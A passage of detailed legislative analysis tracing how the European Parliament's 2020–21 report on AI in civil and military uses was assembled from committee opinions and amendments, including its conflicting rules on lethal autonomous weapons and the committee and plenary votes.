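JURI did little to fit the borrowed paragraphs together. In paragraph 53, taken from Internal Market, it urges governments to assess the risks of AI "before automating activities connected with the exercise of state authority", and to consider safeguards such as supervision by a qualified professional. It repeats this request almost word for word in paragraph 71, taken from Civil Liberties. The safeguards appear a third time in paragraph 58, the only one of the three that cites the directive on professions.

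Paragraphs 26 and 91 both contain the same sentence from Foreign Affairs about including researchers, civil society and companies in making rules for military AI. JURI asks for a common EU position on autonomous weapons in both paragraph 35 and paragraph 49. It also asks twice for research on AI in peacekeeping.

Other paragraphs are in the wrong place. Paragraph 55, on military supply chains, is in the part on civil examples of state authority. Paragraph 91 combines pieces of three opinions on economic competition, global standards and defence, and JURI put it under private international law. This doesn't change what Parliament was asking for, but someone looking for its position on military AI has to read the parts on courts, transport and conflicts of law as well.

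Members also disagreed about the borrowed material in the plenary. Parltrack lists seven paragraphs that they voted on separately in January 2021. Five came from the opinions, and the other two, paragraphs 34 and 37, contain Lebreton's conditions for using autonomous weapons.

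## Amendments, the committee vote and the plenary

Members of the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) submitted 135 amendments in September 2020. Most of the new text in the tabled report that did not come from the four opinions came from these amendments.

The official procedure file lists five shadow rapporteurs (Radev, Ros Sempere, Melchior, Lagodinsky and Dzhambazki). Parltrack lists a sixth, Emmanuel Maurel, a French member of the Left group.

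### Who proposed what

Ros Sempere tabled 57 of the 135 amendments, and JURI accepted well over half of them in some form. Another 15 came from Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish liberal who had succeeded Nethsingha as the committee's chair. The other 63 have no named author in Parltrack's full list, so some may be Melchior's.

The other four shadow rapporteurs tabled their amendments in the committees writing opinions. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2020/2013(INI)* lists 25 amendments by Lagodinsky, all in the Civil Liberties committee. One of them is the source of most of paragraph 72, on mass surveillance, social scoring and the power of private companies. Lagodinsky had asked for an international ban on "highly intrusive social scoring". The ban in the final text covers only large-scale scoring by public authorities to restrict people's rights.

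Radev also tabled an amendment in the Civil Liberties committee about keeping European military AI compatible with that of NATO allies, which is listed in Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Emil RADEV related to 2020/2013(INI)*. The committee left it out of its opinion, but someone tabled it again in JURI, where it became paragraph 47.

Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2020/2013(INI)* lists ten amendments by Dzhambazki, all tabled in the Transport Committee. In one he called for Europe to rely less on foreign data, and the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) made the same demand in paragraph 51 of its report.

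Maurel had the least success. Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2013(INI)* lists five amendments he tabled in Foreign Affairs, including the call for Russia and the United States to stop developing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). He also wanted to blame both countries for obstructing the UN talks, and to make those who deploy military AI answerable before the International Criminal Court if the AI exceeds its limits. None of these proposals appears in JURI's text.

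Some members took the opposite position. One proposed, in amendment 80, that no European rules on military AI should reduce the effectiveness of the armies of EU or NATO countries. Another wanted the European Defence Fund to prioritise robots that keep soldiers out of danger. JURI took up neither proposal.

### Amendments that reached the final text

Paragraph 3 shows how the committee combined competing proposals. Lebreton had required human control over all military AI. Parltrack records that Vázquez Lázara added the word "meaningful", while Ros Sempere extended the rule to civil uses and, in a separate amendment, listed risks such as cyberattacks and interference by third parties. JURI included all of these changes. The resulting rule is very broad and would require meaningful human control at all times over even simple tools such as spam filters.

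Vázquez Lázara's amendment 116 proposed saying that a human must make the final decision in court, which the draft had not said. JURI adopted the point in paragraph 92. Ros Sempere wanted to delete Lebreton's claim that AI makes judgments more rational, but it remained in paragraph 67.

The last of the 135 amendments introduced five principles for AI in defence, which became paragraph 94. *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives the English wording as "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable". The US Department of Defense had adopted the same five principles, in the same order, in February 2020. JURI did not credit the department, and in paragraph 43 it expressed concern about American dominance of AI.

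### Definitions from the liability report

Ros Sempere and Vázquez Lázara both proposed deleting Lebreton's definition of AI as a set of methods. In amendment 30, Parltrack shows, Ros Sempere offered two definitions instead, and JURI put them in paragraph 1:

- An "AI system" is based on software or embedded in hardware. It simulates intelligence by, among other things, processing data, interpreting its environment and acting with some autonomy to achieve specific goals.
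- "Autonomous" means an AI system that interprets input and uses preset instructions without being limited to them, although its goal and its developer's design choices constrain it.

These definitions are almost word for word those in Article 3 of the regulation that Voss proposed in his liability report. Vázquez Lázara's amendment 31 has the same first definition but applies it to the term "artificial intelligence", as García del Blanco's ethics report does. JURI did not vote on those two reports until 1 October, so both members were probably copying from texts that the groups were still negotiating.

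It made sense for the committee to use the same definitions in all its reports, but Voss needed the word "autonomous" to decide which systems should carry strict liability. Asking how far software can go beyond its instructions is reasonable for that purpose. With weapons, the main question is who controls the attack, and JURI's definition of LAWS in paragraph 27 depends on that.

The report therefore uses "autonomous" in two senses. A drone whose operator approves every shot is not a LAWS under paragraph 27, but it can still be autonomous under paragraph 1 if it has advanced software. An ordinary landmine contains no AI, so it is not autonomous under paragraph 1, but it fits a literal reading of paragraph 27's description of LAWS because nobody controls whom it kills.

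JURI called on the Commission to adopt both definitions. The Commission didn't do so in its AI Act proposal three months after the plenary vote. The proposal defined AI by reference to a list of programming techniques.

### Where the broken references came from

The stray reference to "this principle" in paragraph 7 comes from Ros Sempere's amendment 42. In Paet's draft opinion for Foreign Affairs, one long paragraph set out the Martens clause and then made the request to researchers. Ros Sempere seems to have split it into two amendments and put the request first. His amendment also lacked the limit that Foreign Affairs had added to the sentence on certification.

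Paragraph 58 also has a broken reference. It says that people affected by a public authority's AI-based decision should promptly receive "the information mentioned in the previous paragraph". In Lebreton's draft, the previous paragraph was about the right to deal with a human professional. JURI removed that paragraph, and paragraph 57 is now about cybersecurity, so paragraph 58, read literally, entitles these people to prompt information about software vulnerabilities.

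Part of the lost right survived. Vázquez Lázara had proposed that people should be able to contest such decisions, and JURI added the option of having the challenge settled without AI. This is weaker than Lebreton's version, which would have let people ask for a human before any decision went against them.

The strange wording of paragraph 30, on minimum requirements for military AI, comes from Ros Sempere's amendment 64, which already mentioned combatants twice. The amendment also left out a word, so that a system could not be "biased or trained on data", which would have ruled out machine learning. The committee fixed this by prohibiting training on "deliberately incomplete data".

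### Can the rules on autonomous weapons be reconciled?

The most serious inconsistency is in the paragraphs on weapons, where JURI calls for a ban on "killer robots" and then sets conditions for using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The table shows the sources of the main passages in the tabled report.

| Paragraph | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | LAWS are weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. Human operators must always make those decisions. | Ros Sempere's amendments 10 and 61, and Foreign Affairs |
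| 29 | The EU needs a strategy against LAWS and a ban on "killer robots". | Ros Sempere's amendment 63 |
| 34 | LAWS are a last resort, and lawful only if a human can take over at any time. | Lebreton's draft, with additions including Ros Sempere's amendment 70 |
| 37 | States may use LAWS only in defined cases, under procedures open to the public or parliament. | Lebreton's draft |
| 38 | LAWS must comply with the UN convention on conventional weapons. | Lebreton's draft |
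| 39 | The Arms Trade Treaty should cover LAWS. | Almost certainly Lebreton's draft |
| 40 | LAWS must not look human. | Almost certainly Lebreton's draft |

Lebreton's conditions made sense under his own definition of a LAWS as any weapon able to find and attack a target by itself, since such a weapon can have a human supervisor. Ros Sempere replaced that definition with Parliament's 2018 definition and tried to delete what are now paragraphs 37 and 38. The committee accepted the new definition but kept the paragraphs. As a result, paragraph 34 requires strict human control over weapons that, according to paragraph 27, have no meaningful human control.

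Ros Sempere's amendments would not have solved the problem even if JURI had accepted all of them. In amendment 61 he defined LAWS by their lack of human control, but in amendment 68 he would have authorised them only under strict human control. He also did not amend the paragraphs on the arms trade and on humanlike weapons.

One way to reconcile the passages is to assume that "LAWS" has Lebreton's meaning in paragraphs 34 and 37 to 40. The ban would then apply to weapons that nobody controls, and the conditions to weapons that could act alone but have a human in charge. Paragraph 41 offers some support for this reading. In it, JURI opposes funding "LAWS without meaningful human control", and the qualifier would be redundant if all LAWS lacked such control. Many members probably understood the text this way.

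Part of the conflict remains. A drone that picks its own targets under an officer's supervision breaks paragraph 27. Paragraph 34, read alone, would permit it as a last resort because the officer can take over, which presupposes that the drone is already in control.

Alternatively, the conditions may be temporary and apply only until countries agree on a ban. Arms control often works this way, and that reading would explain why JURI wanted to add LAWS to the Arms Trade Treaty while seeking to prohibit them. But the committee did not describe any of the conditions as temporary.

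Where paragraphs 27 and 34 conflict, the stricter rule in paragraph 27 should prevail. It has no exceptions, and JURI tightened a related rule in paragraph 25 so that a human must always assess proportionality rather than just approve a machine's assessment. On this reading, the conditions in paragraph 34 add very little to the prohibition and mainly make Parliament's position look softer than it is.

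### The committee vote

JURI adopted the report on 10 December 2020 by 16 votes to 4, with no abstentions.

| Group | For | Against | Present, no vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Renew | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ID | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ECR | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-attached | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shadow rapporteurs split as well. Melchior and Dzhambazki voted for the report, and Lagodinsky and Maurel voted against it. Radev was not on the list of members present. In Renew, Vázquez Lázara joined Melchior in voting for the report, while Pascal Durand and Stéphane Séjourné voted against it. Heidi Hautala of the Greens voted in favour, unlike Lagodinsky, her group's shadow rapporteur.

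All five Socialists present are missing from the roll call: Ros Sempere, García del Blanco, Franco Roberti, Tiemo Wölken and Bettina Vollath. They include the member who had rewritten more of Lebreton's draft than anyone else on the committee. None of them formally abstained, since the column for abstentions is empty, and the tabled report does not explain why they are missing. The report would still have passed by 16 to 9 if all five had opposed it.

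Of the rapporteurs of the three October reports, Voss supported Lebreton's report, Séjourné opposed it, and García del Blanco has no recorded vote.

### The plenary

Members voted on the disputed passages on 19 January 2021 and on the whole resolution the next day. Parltrack lists separate votes on seven paragraphs. Five of them (28, 33, 34, 37 and 50) concern autonomous weapons, paragraph 22 concerns people who rely entirely on a machine's recommendations, and paragraph 56 concerns facial recognition. Members voted on four of the seven in two parts, including paragraph 34, which contains Lebreton's main condition. They did not vote separately on the definition in paragraph 27 or the call for a ban in paragraph 29.

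According to the European Parliament's official summary, the adopted text still treats LAWS as a last resort that is lawful only under strict human control. It also contains the request to assess a moratorium on facial recognition.

The final vote, 364 to 274, was much closer than those on the three October reports. The S&D, the Greens and the Left together had about 260 seats, so at least a dozen of the votes against Lebreton's report must have come from other groups or non-attached members. The totals do not show why members opposed it.

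The amendments show what some members wanted but did not get. In the Civil Liberties committee, one amendment called on the Commission to consider an absolute ban on facial recognition in public spaces, schools and healthcare buildings. Parliament went no further than a possible moratorium. Another amendment called for an end to all research into making weapons progressively more automated. Lagodinsky had pressed for an urgent EU and international ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Parliament came close to his position in paragraphs 27 and 29 but also kept Lebreton's conditions.

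The European Parliament's press release emphasised human decisions and the need for an EU strategy prohibiting LAWS. Lebreton said after the vote that AI must always remain a tool that assists people, and must never replace them or relieve them of responsibility. His comment describes the amended text better than his own draft, which would have allowed a supervised weapon to choose its own targets.

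The European Parliament's procedure file lists the Commission's formal reply, SP(2021)223, under 9 July 2021. By then the Commission had covered several of the report's civil demands in its proposal for the AI Act, which included a ban on certain social scoring by public authorities and a duty to label deepfakes. These ideas were not unique to Lebreton's report, so their presence in the proposal is weak evidence that the report influenced it.

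The resolutions of 2018 and 2021 do not bind the Parliament elected in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, the firmest expression of Parliament's position on autonomous weapons is still the regulation on the European Defence Fund, which it passed with the Council in 2021 and which runs until the end of 2027. The regulation excludes lethal autonomous weapons from the fund, as the two institutions had agreed earlier, but member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.
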